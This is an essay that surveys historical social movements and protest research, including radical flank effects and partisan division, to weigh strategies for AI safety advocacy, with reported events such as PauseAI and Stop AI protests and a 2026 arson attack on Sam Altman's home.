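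AI alignment resembles Drexler's programme in its origins. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom worked outside mainstream computer science, wrote for general readers and described a catastrophe that the field's own researchers had mostly ignored. The resemblance is weaker now that many leading AI researchers have signed the 2023 statement on extinction risk and nobody needs to be persuaded that AI can do useful things. A more current worry is that the term "AI safety" could share the fate of "nanotechnology", with companies and governments spending heavily under that name on work that does little about loss of control.

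### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms control researcher, proposed a freeze in which the United States and the Soviet Union would both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Earlier arms control had involved complicated limits on types of missile, which few voters could follow. A freeze was easy to understand, and because it applied to both countries, supporters could answer the charge that they wanted America to disarm alone.

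The nuclear freeze campaign began locally. More than 150 Vermont town meetings endorsed a freeze in March 1982, and in June up to a million people gathered in New York to support nuclear disarmament. Ten states held referendums that autumn, and only Arizona voted against. Alongside the mass campaign, Physicians for Social Responsibility described what a single bomb would do to a city and its hospitals, and scientists explained how each side could check that the other was complying with a freeze. America's Catholic bishops lent the campaign their moral authority in 1983.

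President Reagan opposed the freeze and suggested that people who wanted to weaken America were manipulating its supporters. Other opponents used the word "freeze" for a different policy. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner offered a rival resolution for a freeze at equal and much lower levels, which would have let the United States keep building weapons until the Soviets agreed to cuts. Politicians who voted for it could tell constituents that they supported a freeze.

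The House of Representatives passed a nonbinding freeze resolution in May 1983 by 278 votes to 149, and later that month voted to release money for the new MX missile. The Senate rejected the freeze in October. In *A Winter of Discontent* (1990), the political scientist David Meyer argues that politicians absorbed the movement by adopting a weaker version of its demand. Anton Leicht predicts that the same would happen to a popular movement for AI safety.

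Historians still disagree about how much the campaign achieved. In 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty to destroy all their intermediate-range land-based missiles. Lawrence Wittner, a historian of the disarmament movement, gives public protest much of the credit for pushing Reagan towards negotiation. Reagan's admirers say his military build-up forced the Soviets to bargain, and others mainly credit Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985.

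The dates don't clearly favour any of these explanations. Reagan had proposed eliminating these missiles in November 1981, before the American campaign reached its height but after enormous protests in Western Europe. He began to speak more warmly of talks with Moscow in January 1984, over a year before Gorbachev took office, so Gorbachev can't explain that change. 1984 was also an election year, and Reagan had good reason to sound peaceful to voters who feared nuclear war. The freeze campaign had shrunk by the time of the treaty in 1987. It probably made negotiation more attractive to American politicians, but they could not have signed a treaty without a willing Soviet leader.

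Specialists also had influence without mass protests. In 1986 American seismologists, working with Soviet colleagues, set up instruments near the main Soviet test site in Kazakhstan to show that each country could detect the other's tests. That weakened the old objection that nobody could verify a test ban.

PauseAI's demand is close to Forsberg's, since both call for rivals to stop together and both are short enough for a placard. A freeze on AI would be harder to verify than a nuclear freeze. Satellites could photograph missile silos, but a data centre looks much the same from above whatever its computers are doing. Most of the important terms of a nuclear freeze also needed agreement from only two governments, while many companies in several countries can train AI models.

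### Same-sex marriage

American campaigners for same-sex marriage long argued that gay couples were being denied legal rights, such as inheritance and hospital visits. They kept losing referendums, including one in California in 2008. Freedom to Marry, the leading national campaign, then studied undecided voters with its allies and found that many believed straight couples married for love, but gay couples wanted to marry for the legal benefits. Their new advertisements focused on love and commitment, and often featured parents, grandparents, clergy or soldiers speaking about a gay relative or friend.

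Maine's voters approved same-sex marriage in November 2012, three years after rejecting it. Campaigners also won votes in Maryland, Minnesota and Washington on the same day. The Supreme Court legalised same-sex marriage nationwide in June 2015.

Gallup found that support for same-sex marriage rose from 27% in 1996 to 40% in 2009, before most of the advertising changed, and reached 60% in 2015. Younger, more tolerant voters were replacing older ones, and more people knew someone who was openly gay. Maine's two referendums also had different electorates, because the second was held on the day of a presidential election, when more young people vote. The new message may well have helped to win close contests, but it can't account for a trend that started more than a decade before it.

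Many observers feared that gains in court would turn the public against gay people. Bishin and colleagues tested this in an experiment before the 2015 ruling. Each participant read one of four invented news stories. Three were about a court legalising gay rights in Oregon, the state legislature doing so, and a gay pride parade. The control story was about gun control. Participants then said how warmly they felt towards gay people, whether they supported same-sex marriage and how important the issue was to them.

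The stories about the court and the legislature tested the common claim that people resent judges more than elected politicians. Neither story produced a backlash, even among groups disposed to dislike gay people or among people with psychological traits that might make them lash out.

The team also studied the response to two real Supreme Court rulings in favour of same-sex marriage in June 2013. In the days after the rulings, it gave a new sample the gun control story and the same questions, and again found no backlash. Older survey data showed no sign of an earlier backlash on the issue. In *Granting gay rights does not lead to public opinion backlash*, Bishin (2016) extends the conclusion to evangelical Christians and says that the court need not choose between democracy and liberty.

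Participants in the experiment read a single story about one state, which is much milder than watching their own state change its laws. They answered questions immediately afterwards, so the experiment couldn't detect resentment that builds up slowly, although the older survey data partly addresses this. Still, the team looked for a backlash where it was most likely and found none, which makes a large backlash in public opinion improbable.

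After a Massachusetts court legalised same-sex marriage in 2003, thirteen states amended their constitutions in 2004 to ban it. In 2010 Iowa's voters removed three of the judges who had legalised it there. To explain how events like these could happen without any change in opinion, Bishin, Hayes and colleagues (2020) argue in *Elite Mobilization* that leaders of anti-gay organisations mobilised people who already opposed gay rights. *Elite-Led Mobilization and Gay Rights* applies this argument to Iowa, which many consider the textbook case of backlash. The book says that these leaders, mostly white evangelicals, also wanted to increase their own political power.

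Under this explanation, the public isn't to blame for the backlash, but campaigners still have reason to worry. Losing three judges hurt the cause whether or not any voter had changed their mind, and many of the state bans lasted about ten years. An advocate who watches only the polls could miss this kind of damage until election day. Still, same-sex marriage stayed legal in Iowa and later became legal nationwide, so the reaction made the victory slower and harder to win but didn't prevent it.

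The campaign for same-sex marriage had advantages that AI safety lacks. Voters could meet gay couples and see that their marriages did no harm. Granting the demand cost opponents no money, whereas a pause in AI development would cost investors a lot. Legal change also achieved most of what the campaign wanted, since officials had to issue marriage licences once the court had ruled. Engineers would still have to solve alignment after any AI law passed.

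### Farmed animals

Animal advocates have tried two approaches on a large scale, and researchers have measured the results of both. The first is to ask individuals to eat less meat. *Meaningfully reducing meat consumption is an unsolved problem* summarises a 2024 analysis of the most rigorous randomised trials. Across 41 studies, the average effect was 0.07 standard deviations. If consumption followed a bell curve, a typical person who received an appeal would eat less meat than about 53% of those who received none, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect. According to the analysis, no theory, message or method was well validated.

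Faunalytics' *Convincing People To Stop Eating Meat Isn't Easy* reports that appeals to eat less red and processed meat did better, with an effect of 0.25. But people who give up beef may eat more chicken or fish. A cow provides as much meat as a hundred or more chickens, so the switch can increase the number of animals that suffer. The appeals may still be worth making if they are cheap enough, because a small average effect can add up over a large audience.

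The second approach is to press companies to change what they buy. Muehlhauser traces the first major successes to the 1990s, when the activist Henry Spira and the group PETA campaigned against McDonald's. Most later campaigns have asked companies to buy only cage-free eggs. A manager who agrees can affect millions of hens, including those that lay eggs for customers unwilling to pay extra. Faunalytics' *Tactics In Practice* describes one American study in which 55% of consumers would pay nothing more for cage-free eggs.

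Companies kept most of their early cage-free pledges but a much smaller share of those due in 2025. Abby Jade Sarfas reports in *Global Cage-Free Egg Fulfillment Rate Jumps to 92%* that companies had fulfilled 92% of the pledges due by 2024, up from 89% a year before. More than 1,000 pledges, about 40% of the world total, fell due in 2025. By February 2026, companies had fulfilled only 64% of all the pledges due by the end of 2025. If about half of those pledges had fallen due in 2025, the fulfillment rate for that year alone would be only about 35%.

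| Pledges | Fulfilled | Date of count |
|---|---|---|
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2024 | 92% | July 2025 |
| Cage-free eggs, due by 2025 | 64% | February 2026 |
| Better Chicken Commitment, due by 2025 | 6% | February 2026 |

The Better Chicken Commitment sets five requirements for chickens raised for meat, including more space, slower-growing breeds and independent checks. Campaigners started on it later than on eggs, which explains some of the gap. It also requires more than a cage-free pledge, which farmers can satisfy with one change. Companies have resisted slower-growing breeds in particular because they cost more to raise. Of the companies whose commitments were due by 2025, 76% had published no report on them, so some may have made progress without disclosing it.

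Even the better figures may overstate the companies' progress. A reader of *As of July 2025, 92% of cage-free egg commitments* pointed out that counting companies is misleading if the largest egg buyers are the ones that fall behind. Kroger, a huge American supermarket chain, missed its 2025 deadline, according to Humane World for Animals' *Kroger breaks its promise on animal welfare*.

Multinational companies have also kept their cage-free promises in some regions but not others. LiveNews.co.nz's *Asia Left Behind* (2026), a press release from campaigners, compares what ten of them have reported. The hotel group IHG said that 99.2% of its American hotels and none of its hotels in Greater China met its cage-free commitment in 2025. Unilever reported 100% cage-free eggs in Europe and North America and 7% in Asia and Oceania, where its latest figure was from 2023.

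Unilever dropped its global cage-free egg pledge in late 2025. In February, Open Wing Alliance (2026), a coalition of animal groups, criticised Unilever and named Kraft Heinz among the companies that had kept their pledges. In September, Kraft Heinz issued a policy that promises cage-free eggs only in North America and Europe. A company that has already earned good publicity for a pledge loses little by narrowing it, unless campaigners are still monitoring the company.

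The effect of the pledges is hard to separate from the effect of new laws. The share of American hens living outside cages rose from 6% in 2015 to 46%, and The Humane League (2026) now puts it at nearly half. Over the same period, ten states banned cages or restricted the sale of eggs from caged hens. The best evidence comes from a study of 44 countries over 13 years, which took such laws into account. Each additional pledge was associated with a rise of 0.035 percentage points in cage-free housing, or 3.5 points per hundred pledges. Companies may also have made more pledges where farmers were already giving up cages, in which case the pledges had less effect than this figure suggests.

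The evidence that campaigners caused the pledges is stronger. The research group Founders Pledge noticed that many large companies announced pledges just after activists targeted them, sometimes in a joint press release, and that new pledges stopped when campaigning paused. Faunalytics points out that proof would require a shared record of which companies activists approached, when and how.

The two approaches also depended on each other. Peter Singer's 1975 book *Animal Liberation* appeals to individual conscience. A colleague of Muehlhauser asked roughly 40 leaders of the animal movement what had first drawn them in, and more than half named the book. Spira took up the cause after reading Singer. A trial that measures how much meat the average reader eats would not capture the effect of a reader who goes on to change what McDonald's buys.

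Voters also helped in 2008, when Californians approved a ballot measure against small cages and crates. When its backers announced plans for a vote in Michigan, farmers there asked the state for a ban with a longer deadline to avoid an expensive fight.

Some demands on AI companies resemble a cage-free pledge. An outsider can check whether a company let independent evaluators test a model before release, just as an auditor can check for cages. A promise to build only aligned AI is closer to the Better Chicken Commitment, but harder to keep, because nobody yet knows how to guarantee that a very capable AI system is aligned, while farmers do know how to raise slower-growing chickens.

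### Lessons that survive comparison

Campaigners found it easier to win endorsements than to change what anyone did. Members of Congress could vote for both a nuclear freeze and a new missile, and food companies could announce a global promise and keep it only in the West. The marriage campaign avoided this problem because a court could order officials to comply. A legislator's signature on an AI safety statement is likewise only a first step, so advocates choosing a demand can ask who would have to act, who would notice if they didn't, and what the consequences would be.

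Simple demands like "freeze" and "cage-free" were easy to explain, and companies fulfilled the one-part egg pledge far more often than the five-part chicken pledge. But opponents can borrow a simple word and change its meaning, as Jackson and Warner did in their resolution. A short slogan is safer if the campaign has already published exactly what would meet its demand.

The cases give only weak support to the idea that advocates should convince experts in neighbouring fields before they address the public. Drexler offended chemists and his programme made little progress, while the freeze campaign had doctors and physicists on its side. Bioethics, another field that Muehlhauser studied, suggests that outsiders can sometimes do without the experts' support. In 1972 none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. Because doctors had neglected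 the subject, philosophers and theologians were able to take it up, though this annoyed many doctors. By 1984, 84% of schools required such a course. Early writers on alignment benefited from similar neglect. By 2026, AI companies have their own safety teams, so a newcomer has more to lose by treating them with contempt.

### How far historical analogies can go

Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled the young field of AI risk as he saw it in 2016, and partly because good sources were available. These criteria helped him find useful cases but don't produce a fair sample. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the other fields more quickly, and he warns that his impressions of the others are even more likely to be wrong. The four campaigns here are also hand-picked. Replacing the nuclear freeze campaign with the campaign to ban landmines, which won a treaty in 1997,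 would give a more hopeful picture of disarmament.

Failed movements also leave fewer traces. Suppose 100 movements relied on mass marches and 10 of them succeeded. If historians wrote about every success but only one failure in ten, a reader would find 10 successes and 9 failures, and would think marches worked more than half the time. To avoid this, researchers could list all the advocacy groups founded in a certain year and then find out what became of each one.

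Successful movements also tend to be lucky, which makes their strategy look better than it was. In 1969 Congress passed a law that requires American agencies to assess how major projects will affect the environment. It became one of environmentalists' most effective legal tools, yet according to Muehlhauser the large environmental organisations had almost nothing to do with it. A senator devised it, the crucial passage was nearly cut from the bill, and judges later interpreted its vague wording broadly. A campaigner who copied those organisations' methods would have no reason to expect the same result.

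One good counterexample can refute the claim that a strategy is always necessary, even though a few cases can't show how often it works. Wilson writes that public concern drives government action, "not the other way around", but bioethicists shaped American law on medical research without a mass movement. Medical scandals created demand for their advice, and Muehlhauser estimates that $10–20 million from funders was enough to train and employ them. A mass movement may still be the best hope for AI safety, but its advocates have to argue that from the politics of AI, because history doesn't show that every great reform needed one.

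## Protest and the effect of radical groups on moderate ones

Small, disruptive protests can win more attention than large, orderly ones. In April 2023 the climate group Extinction Rebellion held a march in London that drew at least a hundred times as many people as any protest by Just Stop Oil, a smaller group that blocked roads and threw soup at a Van Gogh painting. Berglund, Davis and Finnerty (2026), in *Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience*, found that British newspapers still gave Just Stop Oil more attention that month. But only 16% of the British public viewed the group favourably.

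### The activist's dilemma

Protesters at Berkeley once blocked the path of Matthew Feinberg, one of the psychologists behind moral reframing. He supported their cause but struggled to sympathise with them afterwards, according to Stanford Social Innovation Review. Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff then ran six experiments on protests by movements across the political spectrum (*The activist's dilemma*, 2020). They called a protest extreme if people saw it as harmful to others, highly disruptive or both. The experiments had 3,399 participants in total, according to Dolan (*New psychology research finds extreme protest actions reduce popular support*, 2020).

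In all six experiments, people supported a movement less when its protests were more extreme, and in five they also supported its central cause less. Even sympathisers reacted this way. Conservatives became less supportive of anti-abortion activists who blocked the entrance to a clinic, and liberals became less supportive of anti-Trump activists who held up cars on the way to a Trump event. Feinberg told Dolan that extreme anti-Trump protests also made people more willing to support Trump. Participants thought extreme actions were immoral, so they felt less connected to the activists.

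These same actions also attract the press and put pressure on institutions, which creates a dilemma that activists may not realise they face. Stanford Graduate School of Business describes a pilot survey of 121 activists, all but seven of whom were at least somewhat willing to take extreme action. They expected it to increase public support.

Anthropocene Magazine's *The backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025) reports two newer studies by Jarren Nylund and colleagues in Australia. Participants considered either a peaceful rally or a protest in which activists blockaded a building and sprayed it with paint. As in the earlier experiments, participants supported the disruptive activists less, but this time the researchers found no evidence that they turned against the wider movement or climate action. One of the studies had only 178 participants, all psychology students. If half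 of them considered each kind of protest, the study could reliably have detected only a difference of at least about 0.4 standard deviations, so it might have missed a smaller loss of support.

Some losses may also be temporary. Social Change Lab's *How do different protest tactics and messaging strategies affect attitudes towards animals* reports that disruptive animal rights protests can worsen people's attitudes towards animals in the short term. The organisation's later research suggests that this backlash does not last.

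James Ozden, who has studied protest with Social Change Lab, makes a different objection in *Feinberg et al., 2020*. The experiments showed everyone a protest, but outside the laboratory a disruptive protest usually reaches many more people than a peaceful one. If a march raised support by two percentage points among the 100,000 people who heard about it, it would gain 2,000 supporters. A blockade that raised support by only half a point among five million people would gain 25,000, despite being less persuasive per person.

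But if the blockade lowers support by half a point, its greater publicity loses the cause 25,000 supporters. Ozden's objection therefore depends on whether disruptive protest raises support compared with no protest, which can't be determined by comparing an extreme protest with a moderate one.

### What Just Stop Oil gained and lost

Just Stop Oil began in 2022 with one demand, that the British government stop licensing new oil, gas and coal projects. In a survey of 250 people in July 2023, 83% had heard of the group, but only 17 people could say roughly what it wanted. The sample was not nationally representative, but the gap is very large. Berglund and colleagues suggest that changes in press coverage are one reason for it. Most of the articles they sampled from April 2022 quoted activists, but by June 2023 the share had roughly halved, and newspapers were quoting more politicians and annoyed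 members of the public.

Just Stop Oil may still have drawn attention to its issue. The number of newspaper articles mentioning oil or gas licences rose from 106 in March 2023 to 1,304 in August, following a rise in articles about the group. In the busiest months, though, coverage focused on the protesters, and coverage of licences did not keep pace with it.

Public concern about climate change hardly moved during the campaign, but opinion on new licences did. More people supported a ban than opposed it in May 2023, more opposed it by July, and by February 2025 supporters were ahead again. Berglund and colleagues attribute the temporary shift mainly to the Conservative government, because the voters who changed their minds were Conservatives and few people knew what Just Stop Oil was demanding. The protesters may still have contributed. A minister was calling the Labour Party "the political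 wing of Just Stop Oil" at the time, and that insult could work on voters who disliked the group without knowing anything else about it.

The clearest harm was to the freedom to protest. The government cited Just Stop Oil to justify tougher protest laws, and in July 2024 a court sentenced five of the group's activists to four to five years in prison. Only 29% of people in a 2023 survey favoured prison for non-violent but disruptive protest in general, but a majority in a 2024 survey welcomed the harsh sentences given to Just Stop Oil's activists.

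Harsh punishment can also win sympathy for protesters, but only if people think it is unjust. In a German experiment with 1,132 participants, emphasising the state's strict response to Last Generation, a group similar to Just Stop Oil, did not increase support for the group. The few participants who thought the response was both strict and inappropriate donated more.

### How radicals change opinions of moderates

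Radical groups can help moderate ones by making them look reasonable by comparison, or hurt them by making them seem guilty by association. This is called the radical flank effect.

Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022) tested both possibilities in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*. In their first experiment, 1,116 Americans read about one animal rights group and then about a second, moderate one, whose description was always the same. The first group demanded either better conditions on farms or an end to all use of animals. It either marched peacefully or used radical methods, which were blocking traffic, dousing streets with animal blood and sometimes advocating violence. Each participant saw one of the four combinations. A second experiment, with 1,656 people, used climate groups.

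When the first group used radical tactics, average support for the moderates rose from 5.01 to 5.25 on a seven-point scale in the animal rights experiment, and from 69.3 to 73.2 on a 100-point scale in the climate one. Both gains are about 0.14 standard deviations. If support followed a bell curve, the typical person who read about radical tactics would support the moderates more strongly than about 56% of those who didn't.

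Radical demands had no clear effect on support for the moderates in either experiment. Simpson and colleagues suspect that people outside a movement trust what a group does more than what it says it wants. Radical demands lowered support for the group that made them by 1.9 points on the seven-point scale. Radical tactics lowered support for the radical group by nearly one point, about four times as much as they raised support for the moderates.

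These experiments compared a movement that included radicals to a movement with two moderate groups, so they don't show whether moderates would do better with radical allies or alone. Participants also read about the two groups one after the other, which makes a contrast easier to see.

These participants did not turn against the cause after reading about radical tactics, unlike those in most of Feinberg's earlier experiments. This may be because everyone also read about a peaceful group, so nobody had to judge the cause by its radicals alone.

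### Evidence from real protests

Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues (2024), in *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations*, looked for the same effect during a real campaign. They surveyed 1,415 British people before and after a week in November 2022 when Just Stop Oil blocked the M25, the motorway around London. Support for Friends of the Earth, an older and more conventional environmental group, rose from 50.3% to 52.9%.

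Only part of that rise can have come from the blockade. In Social Change Lab's report on the survey, each one-point increase in a person's awareness of Just Stop Oil went with an increase of 0.09 points in their support for Friends of the Earth. Average awareness rose by 0.21 points, so the effect accounts for a rise in support of about

0.21 × 0.09 ≈ 0.02 points.

Average support rose by 0.06 points, three times as much. A United Nations climate summit began the day before the blockade and may explain much of the rest of the increase. People who followed the news closely that week might also have learned about both groups at once. Social Change Lab replies that if climate news in general had won people over, those who heard more about Just Stop Oil would also have become more supportive of climate policies, and they did not.

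The same average may combine opposite reactions. People who already identified with Friends of the Earth tended to support climate policies more as they heard more about Just Stop Oil, while others tended to support them less. This trend was weak and could be due to chance.

Later research has given mixed results. Dasch, Bellm and colleagues ran two experiments for *The Radical Flank*, one with 485 people about a British campaign over university catering and one with 455 people about an American campaign against fracking. In the catering experiment, adding a radical group increased support for the moderates. In the fracking experiment, it reduced support for the radicals instead.

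In *Radical climate protests shaped portrayals of moderate activists and reader attitudes*, Mayrhofer, Fassnacht and colleagues (2026) studied coverage in Germany of Last Generation and the more moderate Fridays for Future. They used an AI model to classify 2,376 articles and 225,121 reader comments from eight news outlets. After a month with more coverage of Last Generation, news articles became more favourable to Fridays for Future than coverage of Fridays for Future alone would predict. Comments at left-leaning outlets also became more favourable, but those at right-leaning outlets became less favourable. Neither pattern held over longer periods.

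Simpson and colleagues found no such difference between Republicans and Democrats. But their participants read neutral descriptions of the groups, while German readers learned about them from outlets that often took sides. People who comment on news articles are also a small and opinionated part of the public.

| Research | Sample | Support for moderates | Support for the cause |
|---|---|---|---|
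| Feinberg and colleagues | 3,399 people | Not studied | Lower in five of six experiments |
| Simpson and colleagues | 2,772 people | Higher by 0.14 standard deviations | No loss found |
| Ostarek and colleagues | 1,415 people | Slightly higher | No clear effect |
| Mayrhofer and colleagues | 2,376 articles, 225,121 comments | Higher or lower depending on the outlet, and brief | Not studied |

### Violence and votes in the 1960s

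The American civil rights movement provides evidence for both kinds of radical flank effect. The sociologist Herbert Haines studied civil rights organisations' funding from 1957 to 1970 and found that white donors gave more to moderate groups, such as the NAACP, as more radical Black organisations became prominent. Social Change Lab's report cites this as evidence that radicals helped moderates, though donors may have had other reasons to give more.

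In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow examined how Black-led protests between 1960 and 1972 affected voters. In counties near nonviolent protests, the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6 to 2.5 percentage points. Violence by protesters had the opposite effect. To test whether the violence caused the shift, Wasow used variation in rainfall, which keeps people indoors regardless of local politics. He estimated, with wide uncertainty, that violent protests in 1968 moved white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9 percentage points, probably enough to decide that year's presidential election.

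Press coverage seems to explain much of the difference. Newspapers wrote about civil rights when police or white mobs attacked peaceful marchers, but about crime and disorder when protesters started the violence. The British press later wrote about Just Stop Oil in much the same way, as a story of crime and disorder.

Wasow and Haines could both be right. Donors to civil rights groups knew which groups were moderate, but voters had only two main parties to choose from and could punish the Democrats for riots that no moderate group had supported. Radicals might therefore help a moderate organisation raise money but make it harder for it to get a law passed.

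Nonviolent protest can also be very disruptive. Willer told Stanford Graduate School of Business that civil rights activists marched on roads and bridges and broke segregation laws until police arrested them, but still won popular support. He thinks protesters may keep their moral standing when people see the target as plainly unjust.

### What the 3.5% rule covers

The political scientist Erica Chenoweth studied campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to overthrow a government or win territorial independence, and found none that had failed when at least 3.5% of the population took part at the campaign's peak. Activists often cite this finding as a rule that no government can withstand a movement of that size. Chenoweth later identified two exceptions, in Brunei in 1962 and Bahrain in 2011, and has warned against treating the figure as a law.

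Many movements have succeeded with less than 3.5% of the population, so the figure is not a minimum. Reaching it may not be what causes success either, because a movement able to bring so many people onto the streets is usually popular already. The figure includes only people who actively took part, not those who told a pollster they agreed. In the United States, 3.5% is about 12 million people.

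The 3.5% figure is also a poor target for a campaign on AI because the campaigns Chenoweth studied had very different aims, such as overthrowing a government. AI protesters want new laws or changes in company policy. A government may pass an AI law under much less pressure than it would take to bring that government down. But even millions of protesters in one country can't stop a company in another from training AI models.

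### Protest groups and their turnout

PauseAI, which wants a halt to the most powerful models, forbids its members to break the law. Stop AI wants a permanent ban on superintelligence, and its members have blocked the entrance to OpenAI's San Francisco office. In late 2025 that office went into lockdown after a threat purportedly made by someone described as a senior Stop AI member. Transformer reports that both groups condemned all violence.

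Other activists have tried hunger strikes. In 2025 Michaël Trazzi spent a week on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London offices, and a few others held strikes elsewhere in Britain, in India and around San Francisco. He had found a one-day PauseAI protest too easy for a company to ignore. A hunger strike can be hard to ignore, but it doesn't harm or delay the public, so it would not count as extreme by the definition in *The activist's dilemma*. It may avoid some of the hostility that road blockades provoke, although nobody seems to have tested this with AI protests.

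Trazzi also organised the "Stop the AI Race" march in San Francisco in March 2026. Its speakers included Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Holly Elmore, founder of PauseAI's American branch. According to Transformer, between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people gathered outside Anthropic's office. Among other things, the protesters demanded that company heads commit to pausing AI development if everyone else does too. This addresses the company heads' fear of stopping alone, but it is a weaker demand than an unconditional pause and harder to put in a slogan.

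A PauseAI organiser said attendance at the group's earlier San Francisco protests had stayed at roughly 25 to 40 people, and argued that big protests almost always grow out of small ones. A critic who had joined large German protests over internet freedom and a railway station disagreed. In the critic's experience, those protests were big almost from the start, after heavy media coverage, and movements that stay small for many months rarely take off.

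Others replied that the railway protests drew on decades of environmental campaigning in the region. After the 2011 nuclear accident at Fukushima, Germany's existing movement also organised mass protests, while countries without such a movement had very little protest. If they are right, small groups are worth maintaining in case an accident makes many more people want to protest.

By that standard, the Hugging Face incident of July 2026 was an opportunity. Its clearest political results so far have been bills and hearings rather than large marches.

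### The attack of April 2026

Someone threw a Molotov cocktail at Sam Altman's San Francisco home between three and four in the morning on 10 April 2026. Police arrested a suspect outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto in his backpack listing the names and home addresses of other AI executives. He had also written posts about existential risk from AI. These are allegations. Within 48 hours, police arrested two other people, reportedly unconnected to the first suspect, on suspicion of shooting at the house, then released them pending investigation.

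The suspect reportedly posted his 34 messages on PauseAI's Discord chat server over about two years. So few messages on a server open to the public are weak evidence that he had any role in the group. PauseAI said that violence against anyone was "antithetical to everything we stand for".

People who worked on AI safety condemned the attack quickly, but many outsiders did not. Some Instagram users, often under their full names, praised the suspect or asked how to contribute to his bail. Transformer compared them with the admirers of Luigi Mangione, the man accused of killing an American health insurance executive in 2024. Such comments reveal little about public opinion, because people who are appalled may not comment, but they suggest that some people were angry at AI companies for reasons unrelated to extinction.

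Transformer argued that the attack might have been a foreseeable result of warning people about extinction without giving them a broad movement to join. It noted that decades of frightening messages about the climate had not led to comparable violence against oil executives, and suggested that political organising gives angry people an alternative to violence. Others fear that warnings about extinction will lead a few people to think violence is justified. One case is not enough to settle the question, especially because the suspect had already found a group that rejects violence.

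No survey tracked opinion around this attack, as one did around the M25 blockade, so its effect on support for AI safety is unknown. Simpson and colleagues' experiments don't suggest that violence is a useful tactic. They measured opinions only in the few minutes after people read about invented groups, and could not account for the injuries, prison sentences or laws that a real attack might lead to.

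### Whether the public can tell the groups apart

Leicht says radicals help moderates only if the public sees the two as clearly separate. This is plausible, but the experiments don't test it directly. Simpson and colleagues gave each group its own name and description, so participants could easily tell them apart. The researchers expect the benefit to shrink, or even reverse, if opponents convince people that the groups are the same or closely allied. Researchers could test this by telling half the participants that the two groups had the same donors and checking whether the moderates still gained support.

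The public knows much less about AI groups than about climate groups. After the M25 blockade, 92% of British respondents said they had heard of Just Stop Oil, and Friends of the Earth had been campaigning for decades. Only about 1% of Americans could show that they knew of effective altruism in 2025. People who have never heard of any AI safety group can't think better of a moderate one because another is more extreme. If a violent attack is the first they hear of AI safety, they may assume that everyone who warns about AI is alike.

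Protesters and the rest of the AI safety field have real connections. Soares runs a research institute and spoke at the march in San Francisco. Trazzi took part in the Frame Fellowship for AI safety video-makers. According to Transformer, many of the field's best-known figures share donors and speak at effective altruism conferences. Researchers, protesters and the suspect in the April attack have all written about existential risk.

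PauseAI's ban on illegal activity makes it easier to distinguish from Stop AI but less useful as a radical flank. PauseAI differs from cautious research groups mainly in its demands, and in the experiments, radical demands did not clearly help moderates. Stop AI's blockades are closer to the radical tactics that did help them.

Moderate groups can distance themselves from radicals by condemning violence promptly and explaining what they want instead. The Center for AI Safety went further when it parted with John Sherman over his remarks about burning down laboratories. But he stayed in the field as president of another group, the AI Risk Network, so the public may not have noticed much separation. Legislators may be easier to convince than the public, since they can meet and question both groups.

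Just Stop Oil's history shows how opponents can use a shared donor to link a moderate group to a radical one. Dale Vince, a green energy entrepreneur, had given money to both Just Stop Oil and the Labour Party, and newspapers wrote about the connection. Labour won the 2024 election anyway and went ahead with its ban on new oil and gas licences. But nearly every voter already knew Labour, and no AI safety group is that well known.

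## Organised opposition and partisan division

A countermovement is an organised effort to defeat another movement's aims. In *Movements, Countermovements, and the Structure of Political Opportunity* (1996), the political scientist David Meyer and the sociologist Suzanne Staggenborg wrote that one is likely to form when the original movement shows signs of success, its goals threaten some group's interests, and that group can find political allies. By September 2026, all three conditions held for AI safety.

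If Meyer and Staggenborg are right, opposition isn't always a sign of bad outreach. Advocates who are close to passing a law can expect opposition however politely they argue. They have more control over how large it grows and whether it becomes tied to one party.

The side with steadier funding tends to last longer. *Growth and Decline of Opposing Movements* compares 26 American gun control groups with 29 gun rights groups. Groups on both sides grew during policy fights and after events that drew attention to guns, but gun rights groups depended far less on such moments because they had more reliable income.

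A movement can also bring out its opponents' voters. *Movement-Countermovement Dynamics and Mobilizing the Electorate*, a 2018 study of the conservative Tea Party movement, found that Democratic voting in the 2010 Senate elections rose most in counties with many Tea Party rallies. Its explanation is that rallies make a movement look likely to win, so rival organisations warn their own supporters. Activists on both sides may also have been busiest in the same counties, which would produce a similar pattern.

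### How climate change divided the parties

Party leaders are valuable allies for a countermovement because many voters judge an unfamiliar issue by which politicians support it, a signal political scientists call a party cue. Republican voters have become much more sceptical of climate science since the 1990s, and Merkley and Stecula (2020) argue in *Party Cues in the News* that cues from Democrats are a major reason. Republicans heard politicians they disliked warning about the climate and took the opposite view.

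Merkley and Stecula combined nearly 200 opinion polls into a measure of climate scepticism from 1986 to 2014, and used software to track party cues and other possible influences in news coverage. As Big Think explains, Democratic cues in favour of climate science increased before scepticism rose among Republicans, while changes in opinion did not predict changes in the cues.

This order suggests that politicians weren't just following voters, but something else could have influenced both. For example, a climate bill might lead Democrats to speak more often and make Republicans worry about energy prices. Merkley and Stecula therefore also ran an experiment in which about 3,000 Americans read a statement about the scientific consensus with a cue from a Democrat or a Republican. The results supported their explanation.

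Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that exposure to the news strongly predicted conservatives' doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution, although scientists agree on both subjects. Conservatives therefore seem to have picked up their climate scepticism from politics rather than from a general distrust of science.

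An essay from the Breakthrough Institute, an American environmental research centre, criticises the usual account of climate denial for ignoring how Democratic messengers put Republicans off. The criticism is fair, although industry campaigns could also have contributed to denial. Leaders seem to have changed what voters believed about climate, whereas in the gay rights cases they mobilised people who already agreed with them.

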